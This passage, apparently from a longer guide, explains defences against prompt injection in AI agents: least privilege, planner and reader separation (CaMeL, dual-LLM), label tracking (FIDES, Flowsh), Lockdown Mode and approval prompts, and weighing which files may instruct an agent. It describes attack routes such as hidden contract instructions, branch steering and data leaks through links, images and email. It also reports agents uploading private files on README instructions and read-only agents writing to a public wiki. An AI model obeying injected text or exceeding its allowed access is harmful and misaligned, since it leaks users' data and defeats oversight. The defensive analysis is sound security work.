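Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its job requires. An assistant that summarises the contract needs to read one file. It doesn't need the manager's email, the rest of the drive or permission to change anything. If the storage service refuses those requests, they fail even when the model follows the supplier's instruction.

Limiting what an agent can do is harder than limiting an ordinary program, because the same assistant may summarise a contract in the morning and send invoices in the afternoon. One answer is to choose the tools separately for each task. A method called Tool Filter has the model choose the tools a request needs at the start, then removes the others. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested it on the AgentDojo benchmark in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. There, 152 injections succeeded against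 an agent with no added defence, and 20 succeeded against the same agent with Tool Filter.

The filter doesn't help when an attack uses a tool that the task also needs. Sandboxes, which limit the files a program can open and the network addresses it can contact, have the same weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. Users may also have to turn the sandbox on. According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, the agent OpenClaw can run tool calls in a separate container for each session, but this is optional, and OpenClaw's documentation says the boundary isn't perfect.

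### Separate sessions and the Rule of Two

The manager could read the contract in one session and do everything else in another. The first session would have no connectors, so an injected instruction could not make the assistant search the manager's email. The second would have access to email but not to the contract. This separation fails if the manager pastes the first session's summary into the second, because the summary may repeat the instruction, or if the assistant carries a memory from one session to the other.

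Software can separate files in the same way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model reads every file, instructions in a single hostile file can cause it to send all the others to an attacker. In their safer design, a separate model without tools examines each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. At most, a hostile file can then be wrongly counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by replacing it with an actual invoice.

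Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a general limit for each session. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties at once:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers changes the agent makes. An agent that could delete the rival bids would have the third property even if it couldn't send anything.

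mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a response on a security blog, welcomed the move towards hard boundaries and Meta's plain statement that prompt injection is unsolved. Evoke Security (2025) considered the rule a good starting point but not enough. It objected that the rule limits what an agent can do, and that requiring human interaction shifts the burden to users, who often fail to catch problems.

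The rule's protection is also easy to overestimate. Meta labels every combination of two properties "Safe" in its diagram, but claims in the text only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences. As with Willison's conditions, removing one property does not prevent harms such as misleading summaries or phishing messages. Many ordinary office tasks need all three properties. If the manager wants the agent to read the contract, update an internal price sheet and email a colleague, the rule requires either supervision or a way to divide the task.

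### Separating the planner from the reader

One way to limit what a misled agent can do is to have it commit to its actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send a colleague a summary of a contract, the agent plans to read one file and send one email to that colleague's address. An instruction in the contract then can't add a search of the drive or a second recipient. It could still change what the email says, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge.

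The dual-LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between a planner model, which can call tools but never receives untrusted text, and a reader model, which processes that text but has no tools. When the reader finds a delivery date in a contract, ordinary software stores the date in a variable and passes only the variable's name to the planner. The planner can use that name in an email, and the software fills in the date when it sends the message.

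In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the plan is a program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the planner writes it in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. The tags matter because separating the models does not stop an attacker from altering the data that goes into a legitimate call. *CaMeLoT* extends this design by checking plans against formal rules before they run.

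*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to test such guarantees. For one example plan with CaMeL-style tags, it proved that private notes stay secret even if an attacker completely controls the reader's answers, provided the attacker cannot see the contents of refused requests. Those contents may reveal something about the notes, but showing only the name of the refused tool was harmless. A company using such a system should therefore keep the contents of refused requests out of anything an outsider can read.

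This design suits tasks with predictable steps. It is much harder to use with an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the planner isn't allowed to see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for situations the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks.

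It also remained vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Misleading content on the screen can make the reader report a false situation, which sends the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. The attacker can't add a new branch, but following the wrong existing one may still cause harm.

### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, tracks data from the file to the agent's action by giving each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.

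When an agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any source was untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. Suppose the manager, a colleague and the supplier may read the contract, but only the manager and the colleague may read the company's price sheet. The permitted readers of a comparison between them are

{manager, colleague, supplier} ∩ {manager, colleague} = {manager, colleague}.

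Before each tool call, software checks the labels against the company's rules. An integrity rule permits a consequential action only if the decision to take it came entirely from trusted sources. A confidentiality rule permits data to be sent only to people on that data's list of readers. The software ignores the model's judgement, so an instruction that persuades the model that an action is authorised does not affect the check.

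A serious drawback of simple label tracking is that once the model reads the contract, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, including a harmless email the manager asked for. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted text in a variable, as in the dual-LLM design, so that the planner's context stays trusted. If the planner needs a fact from the contract, it can ask the reader for an answer in a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so a company might let the planner act on it even though it came from an untrusted file.

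Labels can also prevent mistakes that involve no attacker. Microsoft describes an agent that answers email for a user named Alex. The agent reads an email from Priya with a preview of the quarterly sales and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Only Alex may read a reply that draws on both emails, so the software won't send it to Marco on its own.

### One task through a labelled system

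Suppose the manager asks an agent to read the supplier's new contract, enter its prices in the internal price sheet and email a summary to a colleague. The request is trusted and the contract is untrusted. The permitted readers are the same as in the comparison above.

The company uses the integrity and confidentiality rules and adds a rule that untrusted values may enter the price sheet only with approval. An action that breaks one rule goes to the manager for approval. The software blocks any action that breaks both the integrity and confidentiality rules, because that combination is typical of data theft.

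The agent fetches the contract, and the software stores the text in a variable. The planner calls the reader to extract each product's price as a number. Neither step changes anything or sends data out, so the software allows both. The planner then requests an update to the price sheet. The decision to update it came from the manager's request, but the prices came from the supplier, so the software shows the manager the old and new figures and waits for approval. The reader then writes the summary, and the planner sends it by email. The software allows this because the manager supplied the colleague's address and the colleague is allowed to read everything in the message.

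The table adds three actions that weren't part of this plan.

| Action | Decision based on | Recipients may read the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the contract in a variable | Manager's request | No recipients | Passes |
| Extract the prices with the reader | Manager's request | No recipients | Passes |
| Enter the new prices in the sheet | Manager's request | Yes | Needs approval |
| Email the summary to the colleague | Manager's request | Yes | Passes |
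| Email the colleague after the planner has read the contract itself | Request and contract | Yes | Needs approval |
| Email internal prices to the supplier because the manager asked | Manager's request | No | Needs approval |
| Email internal prices to the supplier because the contract said to | Request and contract | No | Blocked |

The harmless task therefore needs one approval. If a single model had read the contract directly, the email to the colleague would have needed approval too. Companies can choose looser rules. Microsoft's example policy for posting to a Teams channel allows a message from a trusted context even if it reveals data to new readers, on the assumption that the user meant to share it. Under that policy, the manager could send internal prices to the supplier without further approval.

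After the update, the sheet is hard to label because it contains both the supplier's prices and the company's own figures. If the software labels the whole file untrusted, every later task that reads it faces the same restrictions. If it removes the label once the manager approves, the supplier's figures become as trusted as the company's own.

### Measured security and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues counted no real injection successes against FIDES in AgentDojo when its policies were on, and 21 when they were off. About 21 injections also got past Tool Filter, so hiding text in variables was not enough when the planner could still choose to open them.

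Agents with these protections completed far fewer ordinary tasks. When nobody was attacking it, an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o completed about 84% of tasks, averaged over AgentDojo's four environments. It completed about 42% with simple label tracking and the same kind of policies, and about 50% with FIDES. The stronger reasoning model o1 used the variables more skilfully and raised FIDES's result in the travel environment from 41% to 68%, so some of the loss came from the limits of the models available at the time.

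FIDES failed other tasks by design. Many banking tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as making a payment. FIDES blocks these because the file, not the user, determines the action. A company that wants an agent to follow a supplier's installation guide would have the same problem.

Costa and colleagues labelled every field untrusted if the benchmark ever placed an attack there. The result of zero therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not how often a company would label its own files correctly.

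*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a successor from Microsoft researchers, extends labels to the command line, where agents run programs that can each read and change many files. It tracks which files and network addresses a command uses as the command runs. It holds back changes to files until it has checked the labels, and it checks each network request before sending it. It also stores labels with the files, so a file that the agent wrote from an untrusted contract on Monday is still untrusted in a new session on Friday.

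Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, each run three times, and on 19 attack tasks built from them. They assumed that once the hostile text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything it produced. They compared Flowsh with three sandboxes and with simple label tracking. In one setting, an ideal approver answered permission requests. In the other, the agent worked alone and the software blocked anything that would have needed approval under a label system.

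| Protection | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed with approvals | Tasks completed alone | Successful attacks when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 6.7 | 96% | 94% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 5.7 | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 | 47% | 47% | 0% |
| Simple label tracking | 1.8 | 61% | 35% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 1.2 | 88% | 59% | 0% |

Flowsh was clearly better than the other protections that stopped every attack, but an agent working alone lost more than a third of the tasks it could do in the lax sandbox. The losses were concentrated in tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data, where Flowsh completed 21 of 27 runs with approvals and only six of 27 without them. It completed all 24 runs that used only trusted data or only public data. The manager's task is one of the harder kind because it combines a stranger's contract with an internal price sheet.

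The protection also made completed office tasks take about 25% longer and use 55% more tokens when approvals were available. Kim and colleagues wrote the 17 tasks themselves and ran them in a simulated workplace, so the completion rates may differ in real offices.

### Less restrictive labels and first products

Much of the lost work comes from overly cautious labeling. If a model reads ten documents and uses one, simple tracking still attaches the labels of all ten to its answer. *Sightline* (2026) calls these unnecessary labels label creep, and estimates which inputs influenced an output. In tests on AgentDojo, its method removed more label creep than any of seven alternatives, the best of which removed 38.3%. No attack call got past the integrity policy in the test. But the method removed the labels from a small fraction of attack-related data, so its protection depends partly on the accuracy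 of its estimates.

A different problem is that an agent may be unable to continue after it reads one untrusted file. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that checks tool results before they enter the context and gives the agent controlled ways to recover. The system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks across the test settings, with no successful attack observed in 1,320 protected runs.

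Developers can already try this approach. Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May, according to its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). By default, the toolkit hides untrusted tool results from the main model and sends them to a reader without tools. Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add experimental label checks to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, but these cover only selected tools.

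In Agent Framework, if a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats its output as trusted and public. Forgetting to label a connector for supplier files would therefore remove the protection the developer expected, without warning. Microsoft has asked users whether the default should be untrusted instead, which would be safer but would interrupt more tasks. GitHub's connector labels everything in a private code repository as trusted, even though an employee may have copied some of it from elsewhere.

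### Closing the exits

A company without a labelling system can still close the paths by which data could leave, but it has to consider every kind of path, including the less obvious ones.

A web request can carry data out even when the agent is only reading a page, because the address can contain private text. Flowsh therefore treats every request as a possible message to the site's owner. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents with read-only web access wrote to a public wiki and communicated with other agents. A list of permitted sites reduces this risk, but EchoLeak and the attack on Bard showed that a permitted site can pass data on to someone else.

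Images in an answer can also carry data out, as the published thefts showed, and so can links if the user clicks them. Microsoft recommends treating links to any site not on an approved list as public channels, so that a label system won't put confidential data in them. An app can also refuse to display external images.

Email is harder to restrict because sending private information to the right people is often the purpose of the task. The software has to compare the recipients with the people who may read the contents. Changing a file's sharing permissions needs the same comparison because it can give an outsider access to the price sheet without sending anything. A link that anyone can open has no definite list of recipients, so it is safest to assume that the link makes the file public.

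#### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode closes many of these exits with one setting. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 and had begun offering it to free and paid personal accounts by June, when Willison (2026) wrote that it looked "really good". OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says the mode is for people and organisations at higher risk and that most users don't need it.

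According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current version of the mode limits ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of web pages, so results may be out of date. ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers. The mode also turns off deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and prevents users from giving generated code network access. Users can still upload files, and the mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory.

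How the mode treats connected apps depends on the type of account. In personal and small business accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when either would conflict with its protections. In administrator-managed workplaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app, so the administrator has to decide which actions to allow. OpenAI advises against enabling any action that makes changes unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. This advice is relevant to sharing permissions because outsiders can sometimes see when they change.

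A manager can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which leaves the decision to the person an attacker might be trying to deceive. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI doesn't claim that the mode stops every leak. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had bypassed the mode and accessed a user's chat history, and that OpenAI had patched the flaw.

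#### Microsoft, Google and Anthropic

The comparable protections at Microsoft, Google and Anthropic apply to particular products or to particular routes by which data can leave. They include Copilot's settings for sensitive files and external emails, Gemini's removal of suspicious links, and the limits on Claude's web-fetching tool. Anthropic's Claude Code agent can also run in a sandbox.

The standard sandbox in Kim and colleagues' test combined two Claude Code profiles. It blocked changes to critical configuration files and allowed network access only to common services such as GitHub. Three of 39 attacks succeeded against it, all through one file that the sandbox didn't protect. The network restrictions also prevented some legitimate tasks.

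Even a correct setting can fail because of a fault in the product. For several weeks in early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot read and summarised emails that organisations had marked as confidential, even though they had configured their labels and data-loss policies correctly, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026). Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February but hadn't finished by the middle of the month. A company can look for such faults by regularly asking its assistant about a harmless test file that the assistant shouldn't be able to read.

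### Asking the user

Most of these systems leave the decision to a person when the rules can't settle a question. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most requests are presumably harmless and deserve approval, so the 93% alone isn't evidence of carelessness. The declining attention is more worrying, because a hostile request may come after dozens of routine ones.

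Reducing the number of approval requests should help. At the rates in the office tests, an employee who completed 20 tasks a day would receive about 134 requests a day with the lax sandbox and 23 with Flowsh. In 39 of the 45 attack runs in which the hostile text reached the model, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack, so the approver had not answered any harmless requests beforehand.

But that experiment used an ideal approver that refused every action the attack had influenced and approved all the others, so no attack could succeed with approvals switched on, whichever protection was in use. Kim and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether Flowsh's approval requests help real people decide correctly.

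The content of an approval request probably matters as much as the number of requests. If the agent requests permission to run an unfamiliar command, the manager has to predict what the command will do. The manager can more easily judge a request to send internal prices to the supplier, with a note that the supplier's contract influenced the agent's decision. Labels make such requests possible because they record where the data came from and who may read it. Microsoft plans to use labels this way, although it admits that approvals in Agent Framework are still coarse and don't explain the full reason for a request.

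Flowsh can hold a command's file changes until it has identified them, then request approval for them together. It can't do this with an email or web request, because nobody can recall data that has reached an outside server. Companies could therefore require prior approval only for actions they can't reverse, and let people review reversible changes afterwards. This would reduce interruptions, but someone would still have to review the changes before others relied on them.

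### False figures in a permitted answer

All these limits apply to an agent's actions, but an attacker may only need to change the text it writes. When Costa and colleagues counted successful injections against FIDES, they excluded attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or revealing confidential data. They also note that an email could make the model reading it produce an empty summary. FIDES would still deliver that summary to the right person, because doing so breaks none of its default rules.

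The same thing can happen in the manager's task. Suppose the visible page of the contract gives a price of $4.70 per unit, but the text that reaches the reader gives $4.10. The reader returns 4.10, a number, as the planner requested. The approval request shows the price sheet changing from last year's price to $4.10, and the manager approves it because the figure seems reasonable. The email to the colleague passes every check, and the colleague then sets a budget that is too low or tells a customer that the company can offer a discount.

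The label correctly records that the figure came from an untrusted file, but it can't show that the figure is wrong. It also has no effect once a colleague reads the email and acts on it, because no software checks a decision the colleague makes alone. Lockdown Mode has the same gap.

Restricting the form of the answer limits how an attacker can change it, but the attacker may still get what they want. For example, if the planner accepts only a yes or no on whether a contract contains a penalty clause, a malicious supplier could still plant text in the file that produces a false "no".

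Software could make such errors easier to catch by showing the label where people use the data. The email could state that its prices came from the supplier's contract, and the approval request could show an image of the relevant part of the page next to each new figure. The manager would then see $4.70 beside the proposed entry of $4.10 before the price sheet changed.

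## Deciding which sources to trust, and deciding again

A label beside the $4.10 could show the manager that the price came from the supplier's contract. The manager would still have to decide how much to rely on that price, and the agent would have to decide what to do with any instructions in the same file. These decisions depend on different evidence, although people describe both as "trusting the file".

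### Facts, authors and authority

Trusting a file's facts means believing its statements, and trusting its author means expecting that person to be honest and careful. Granting a file authority means letting its instructions direct the agent's actions.

In ordinary work, how much a manager trusts a document's author often doesn't match how far the document can be relied on for a particular purpose. A colleague whom the manager trusts completely can write a memo with an out-of-date price. The contract is the best evidence of what the supplier wants to charge, even if the manager thinks the supplier is dishonest. The manager might also ask an agent to lay out a report like a template from an unknown publisher. The agent should then copy the template's headings and margins, but the request implies nothing about the publisher's character.

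The manager can check a fact against other evidence, such as last year's invoices, and can judge an author by past conduct. Inspecting a file can't show whether it has authority, because that comes only from someone entitled to direct the agent, who can also limit it. For example, a company's style guide can govern a memo's spelling but not who receives it.

An agent can therefore use a file that has no authority to instruct it. For example, it can report that a contract requires payment within ten days and warn that this is shorter than usual, without making the payment.

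### The argument from user supply

Someone who wants agents to act on uploaded files without asking questions could argue like this:

1. The user supplied the file.
2. The user therefore knows and accepts what the file contains.
3. The user has the authority to direct the agent.
4. By supplying the file, the user passes that authority on to its contents.
5. The agent may therefore follow the instructions in the file.

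Premise 1 is true when the user uploads a file. It is doubtful when a search finds a document that a stranger shared, and false when an index supplies a passage from a file the user has never opened.

Premise 2 fails even for many uploads. The manager may have read only the first few pages of the contract, or may be uploading it to avoid reading it. Even a manager who read every page could have missed text that only the extractor returned.

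Premise 3 is true within limits. A purchasing manager who may approve orders of up to $10,000 can't authorize an agent to follow a file's instruction to approve one for $50,000. The application's developer may also have prohibited certain actions for all users, and those rules still apply when the user has authorized the agent to follow a file's instructions.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is its weakest premise. Handing over a file shows that the user wants the agent to read it. Similarly, a human assistant asked to summarise a contract would not carry out orders written in its margins. To give the file authority, the user has to do something more, such as asking the agent to follow its instructions.

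The argument is much better if it is limited to low-risk instructions in a file that the user supplied for a task, and only those the agent must follow for the task to make sense. An agent could then apply a style guide without asking about every change. But the argument would not cover a request in the style guide to search the manager's email, because the task doesn't need that.

### Rules from OpenAI and Anthropic

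The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, rejects premise 4 as a default (OpenAI, 2025). It ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's fixed rules at the top, followed by system messages, developers, users and default guidelines. File attachments, quoted text, images and tool outputs rank below all of these and have no authority, so the model must treat any instructions in them as information.

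The rule covers both attachments and tool outputs, so the contract should have no authority whether the manager uploads it or a connector fetches it. It also covers text that a user pastes into a message without marking where it begins and ends. The model should try to infer the boundaries and treat the pasted text as a quotation, especially if the user might not have noticed an instruction in it or if following the instruction would do something irreversible. In those cases, the model should ask the user before following the instruction, if it can.

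A developer or user can delegate authority to a file. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer service assistant may not offer free shipping. The developer gives it a customer's communication preferences and tells it to use them for style only. The preferences include a phrase of thanks to add to every answer and a demand for whatever shipping discount the customer requests. When the customer asks for free shipping, the assistant should refuse but include the thanks. Refusing without the thanks also counts as a violation, so a model can fail by ignoring too much of a file as well as by following too much of it.

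Users can also delegate authority without saying so. When someone asks a coding agent to add a feature, OpenAI expects the agent to follow relevant README files and instruction files for agents. The agent should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the agent should ask. In other cases, it should make its best guess and state its assumption prominently in the final answer.

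OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. An August 2026 update, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, included clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. A larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the texts and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, so the default against following instructions in files very probably still applies.

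The October revision changed how OpenAI classifies the problem. The 2025 text listed hidden instructions on a website as one way a model could end up pursuing the wrong goal, in the same category as misunderstanding its user. According to Mowshowitz, manipulation by third parties is now a separate category of risk. OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling side effects from the top level of authority to the user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports Claude Opus's view that it changes nothing in practice. Formally, the change gives the supplier no new power, because a contract without authority can't override a user-level principle. It could matter when a manager tells an agent to follow a guide and not to worry about the consequences.

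Anthropic's approach starts from roles and judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) names three kinds of principal, the parties on whose behalf Claude acts: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. A supplier whose contract Claude reads is not a principal, so its role does not oblige Claude to follow its instructions.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. They accept that clear rules make more sense when mistakes would be severe or when the lack of a firm commitment would reward manipulation. Prompt injection fits that description well, because if a model follows a document's instructions whenever they seem reasonable enough, an attacker benefits from making them seem reasonable.

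The two approaches lead to the same answer about the supplier's hidden instruction, but they could differ in harder cases. A company can predict and test a fixed default more easily, whereas a model that relies on judgement may cope better with a file whose purpose nobody foresaw. The difference is smaller in practice, because OpenAI follows its default with several paragraphs on when to depart from it, and those depend on "context, common sense, and careful judgment".

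Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution is evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI admits that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic admits that Claude may fall short of the constitution. Attack success rates are better evidence.

### A style guide, an invoice and a setup guide

A manager uploads the company's style guide and asks the agent to revise a memo to match it. The agent has to apply the guide to do this, so the manager has delegated authority over wording and layout to the guide. Suppose the guide also tells staff to send each finished memo to an outside editing service. This instruction is related to the task, and the company may use such a service. But sending a confidential memo to the wrong people is irreversible, so under OpenAI's guidance the agent should ask the manager before sending it. It should ask even if the manager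 owns the file, since the manager may have adapted it from somebody else's template.

An invoice is harder because its purpose is to request an action. The manager forwards the agent an invoice for $3,200, due by the end of the month, with a bank account number, and writes, "Please deal with this." The agent may prepare a payment, but its authority to do so comes from the manager's request and the company's payment rules. The invoice supplies only the payment details.

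The most dangerous line in a fraudulent invoice may be the account number. Because it isn't an instruction, a model that ignored every command in the file could still send the money to a thief. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the October 2026 Model Spec includes an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This rule is sensible because it responds to a change in an important fact, whether or not the invoice looks suspicious. It works only if the manager it asks then checks the new details with someone at the supplier, using a phone number from the company's own records. Comparing the request with the invoice won't reveal the fraud, because the details will match.

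In the third case, the manager uploads a guide to installing some software and tells the agent to follow it. This is explicit delegation, and an agent that refused to take instructions from the file would be useless. The delegation covers downloading the program and changing its settings, but not uploading a private file to an outside server, because nobody who asks for an installation would normally expect that. Kao and colleagues found that agents often followed instructions in a README to upload private files in this way.

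The manager's request can't settle every step in advance. An installation guide may have a legitimate reason to delete old files, open a network port or create an account. The agent has to compare each step with the purpose of the request and with what the manager probably knows is in the guide. A request to follow the guide covers more if the manager wrote it than if they downloaded it a minute ago.

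### Who makes the decision

Four parties contribute to the decision, and each has information that the others lack. The user knows what the task is for and often where the file came from. But when uploading the file, the user sees only the page and may only be able to choose whether to attach it. Few people would think of attaching a file as granting it authority.

An administrator who enables a connector makes a decision for many people about files that don't exist yet, written by people who may not have joined the company. The available controls are also set in advance for many people. For example, an administrator can choose which Google Drive actions ChatGPT may use, or which SharePoint sites to leave out of Copilot's index.

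These controls determine what an assistant can read and do, but not which files it may take instructions from and which it may use only for information. If an administrator leaves a SharePoint site in the index, for example, the assistant can use every readable file there as a source, and how it handles any instructions in them depends on the model. Administrators can use the access controls to make the distinction firmer indirectly, by keeping skills and other instruction files in a folder that only a few people can edit.

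The provider decides how files reach the model, what the model learns to do with them, and what the default settings are. Defaults matter because many customers keep them. OpenAI's default for Drive actions depends on the type of workspace, so two companies with identical files could start with different risks even if neither changes a setting.

The last decision about whether to trust an instruction comes when the model processes it. OpenAI asks the model to consider which tool returned the text, how trustworthy that tool is, and how much the user probably knows about the instructions. OpenAI also recommends that developers give the model enough information to judge this, such as whether a command will run on the user's own computer or in a disposable test environment.

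Information about who wrote or supplied a file is often missing. None of the upload formats in Pulipaka and colleagues' study had a field for it. A model can't reasonably judge how well the user knows a file from only its name and text. Providers could improve these judgements by passing on to the model what the storage system already records, as long as the model can distinguish that record from claims in the file itself.

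The organisation that uses the agent remains responsible for the result, as David C's advice for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre implies. It can't meet that responsibility by pointing to the model's training.

### Membership and location as evidence

Many companies would like a simple rule under which an agent trusts files from colleagues and distrusts files from outsiders. There is a good case for this rule, because outsiders usually can't write to internal folders, and employees who misuse their access can be identified and disciplined. Employees also need agents to follow internal checklists and procedures, and an agent that trusted these no more than a web page would be of little use.

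OpenAI uses location in a similar way. It tells its models that an instruction file in the current project directory is likely more trustworthy than a text file in a downloads folder, and that a random web page deserves no trust.

A numerical example shows how much such evidence could be worth. Suppose one file in 10,000 is hostile. Suppose also that 80% of harmless files come from internal folders, but only 20% of hostile ones do. The probability that an internal file is hostile is then

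(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 9,999) ≈ 1/40,000,

while for a file from outside it is about 1 in 2,500. With these invented figures, an outside file is 16 times as likely to be hostile, which is a good reason to examine it more closely.

The case against the rule is that a file's location shows where it is, not who wrote it. If the manager moves a guide from the downloads folder to the project folder, it becomes more trusted under the rule even though its text hasn't changed. A contractor's paragraph, a downloaded template and a memo drafted from the supplier's contract can all be stored in an internal folder under an employee's name.

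Membership is also weaker evidence for a group than for a person. Suppose each employee's account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year. If five people can edit a procedure, the chance that an attacker gains control of at least one of their accounts is about 0.5%. If 300 people can edit it, the chance is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26,

or 26%, assuming that the compromises are independent. A folder open to the whole company can therefore be a poor place for instructions that an agent will follow, even if every employee is honest.

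The percentages in the first example would also change once attackers learned of the rule, since they would have more reason to get their files inside. A file's location is still useful for deciding which files to screen first and how much to rely on routine facts, but it is too weak as evidence to justify an irreversible action. Before taking one, a company would do better to check who could change the file and when they last did, because those facts better indicate who is giving the instruction.

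### Events that should reopen a decision

A decision to trust a file depends on conditions that can change while the file stays in the same place.

| Event | What may have changed | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| An edit after approval | The text | The new passages and any authority the file has |
| A new collaborator | Who can make the next edit | Whether that person needs to edit or only to read |
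| A compromised account | Who really made earlier edits | Every version since the break-in began |
| A new connector permission | The harm a misled agent could do | All the sources the agent reads |
| A new extractor or model | What the model receives, or how it responds | Results on a fixed set of test files |
| A disclosed flaw | The reasons for the original approval | Whether to suspend the feature until there is a fix |

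Edits are the easiest of these to notice, because most storage services record them. A new collaborator is worth reviewing before they edit anything. Some connectors always fetch the current version of a file, as Claude's does for a selected Drive file, so a malicious sentence could reach the model moments after someone typed it, long before a weekly review of changes.

When an account is compromised, the company has to review past files again, because the attacker's edits carry a trusted colleague's name and a reviewer who relied on that name would have approved them. The review has to start from the earliest time the attacker could have had access. If the company discovered the break-in on Friday but the attacker got in three weeks earlier, it has to recheck the files from those three weeks.

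Companies may not review which sources they trust when an assistant gains a new permission, because no file has changed. Suppose an assistant has summarised supplier contracts for a year without access to email, and an administrator then lets it send messages. Each contract is as likely to contain an injection as before, but a successful injection could now make the assistant email rival bids to a competitor. The administrator's earlier decision to allow outside contracts was reasonable when the assistant couldn't send messages, but it may no longer be.

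An update to the extractor or model can also change the risk, even if the files stay the same. Companies that approve files by content could record a hash, a short code computed from data that changes if the data does. But a Word file's hash will stay the same if a new extractor begins to return the file's hidden text. A second hash, computed from the extracted text, would reveal that change. Neither hash would show whether a new model responds differently to the same text, so the company would have to repeat its tests after a model update. Motwani's results for two Claude models show how large that difference can be.

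When a researcher discloses a flaw, a company may have to decide whether to keep using the affected feature before the vendor has finished fixing it. Microsoft's incomplete fixes for Copilot in Word showed that a notice of a fix is not by itself enough reason to restore full trust. For many companies, a proportionate response would have been to suspend the feature for outside documents and keep it for other documents.

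### Approval once, for each version or for each action

Suppose an agent consults an internal pricing policy 20 times each working day, and someone edits the policy twice a week. If the manager approves the file once, they get only one approval request. Approving each version means two requests a week, and approving every use means 100 a week.

Most connectors need the user's approval only once. After the user connects Google Drive, ChatGPT can also search files that appear or change later. This is convenient and suits material that the agent only needs to read. But the user approved the source at a particular time, and the approval lasts through every event in the table unless somebody withdraws it.

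Cornelißen reports that, under the October 2026 Model Spec, a model should not store a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. The principle concerns memory, but the reasoning applies equally to files and points towards narrower approvals. A manager who asks an agent to follow an installation guide today has not asked it to follow whatever the guide contains next month.

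If someone must approve each version of a document, the agent uses only text that a person has accepted. Uploading a file gives some of this protection, because the agent receives a copy that later edits to the original don't change. For a shared file, suggested edits in Google Docs work better. If the connector skips suggestions until someone accepts them, as Claude's does, a contractor could suggest changes and an employee could decide which to accept.

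This method suits files that instruct agents, such as skills and procedures, because they are few and change rarely. It has two drawbacks. First, a reviewer who looks at the page may miss hidden text, so the review should also cover the extracted text. Second, the agent may need a file while its new version awaits approval. If it continues with an old pricing policy, for example, it may quote prices the company has withdrawn. Shen and colleagues found that agents often acted wrongly on outdated policies, so a company can't assume the older version is safer. For an important change, it may be better to pause the task.

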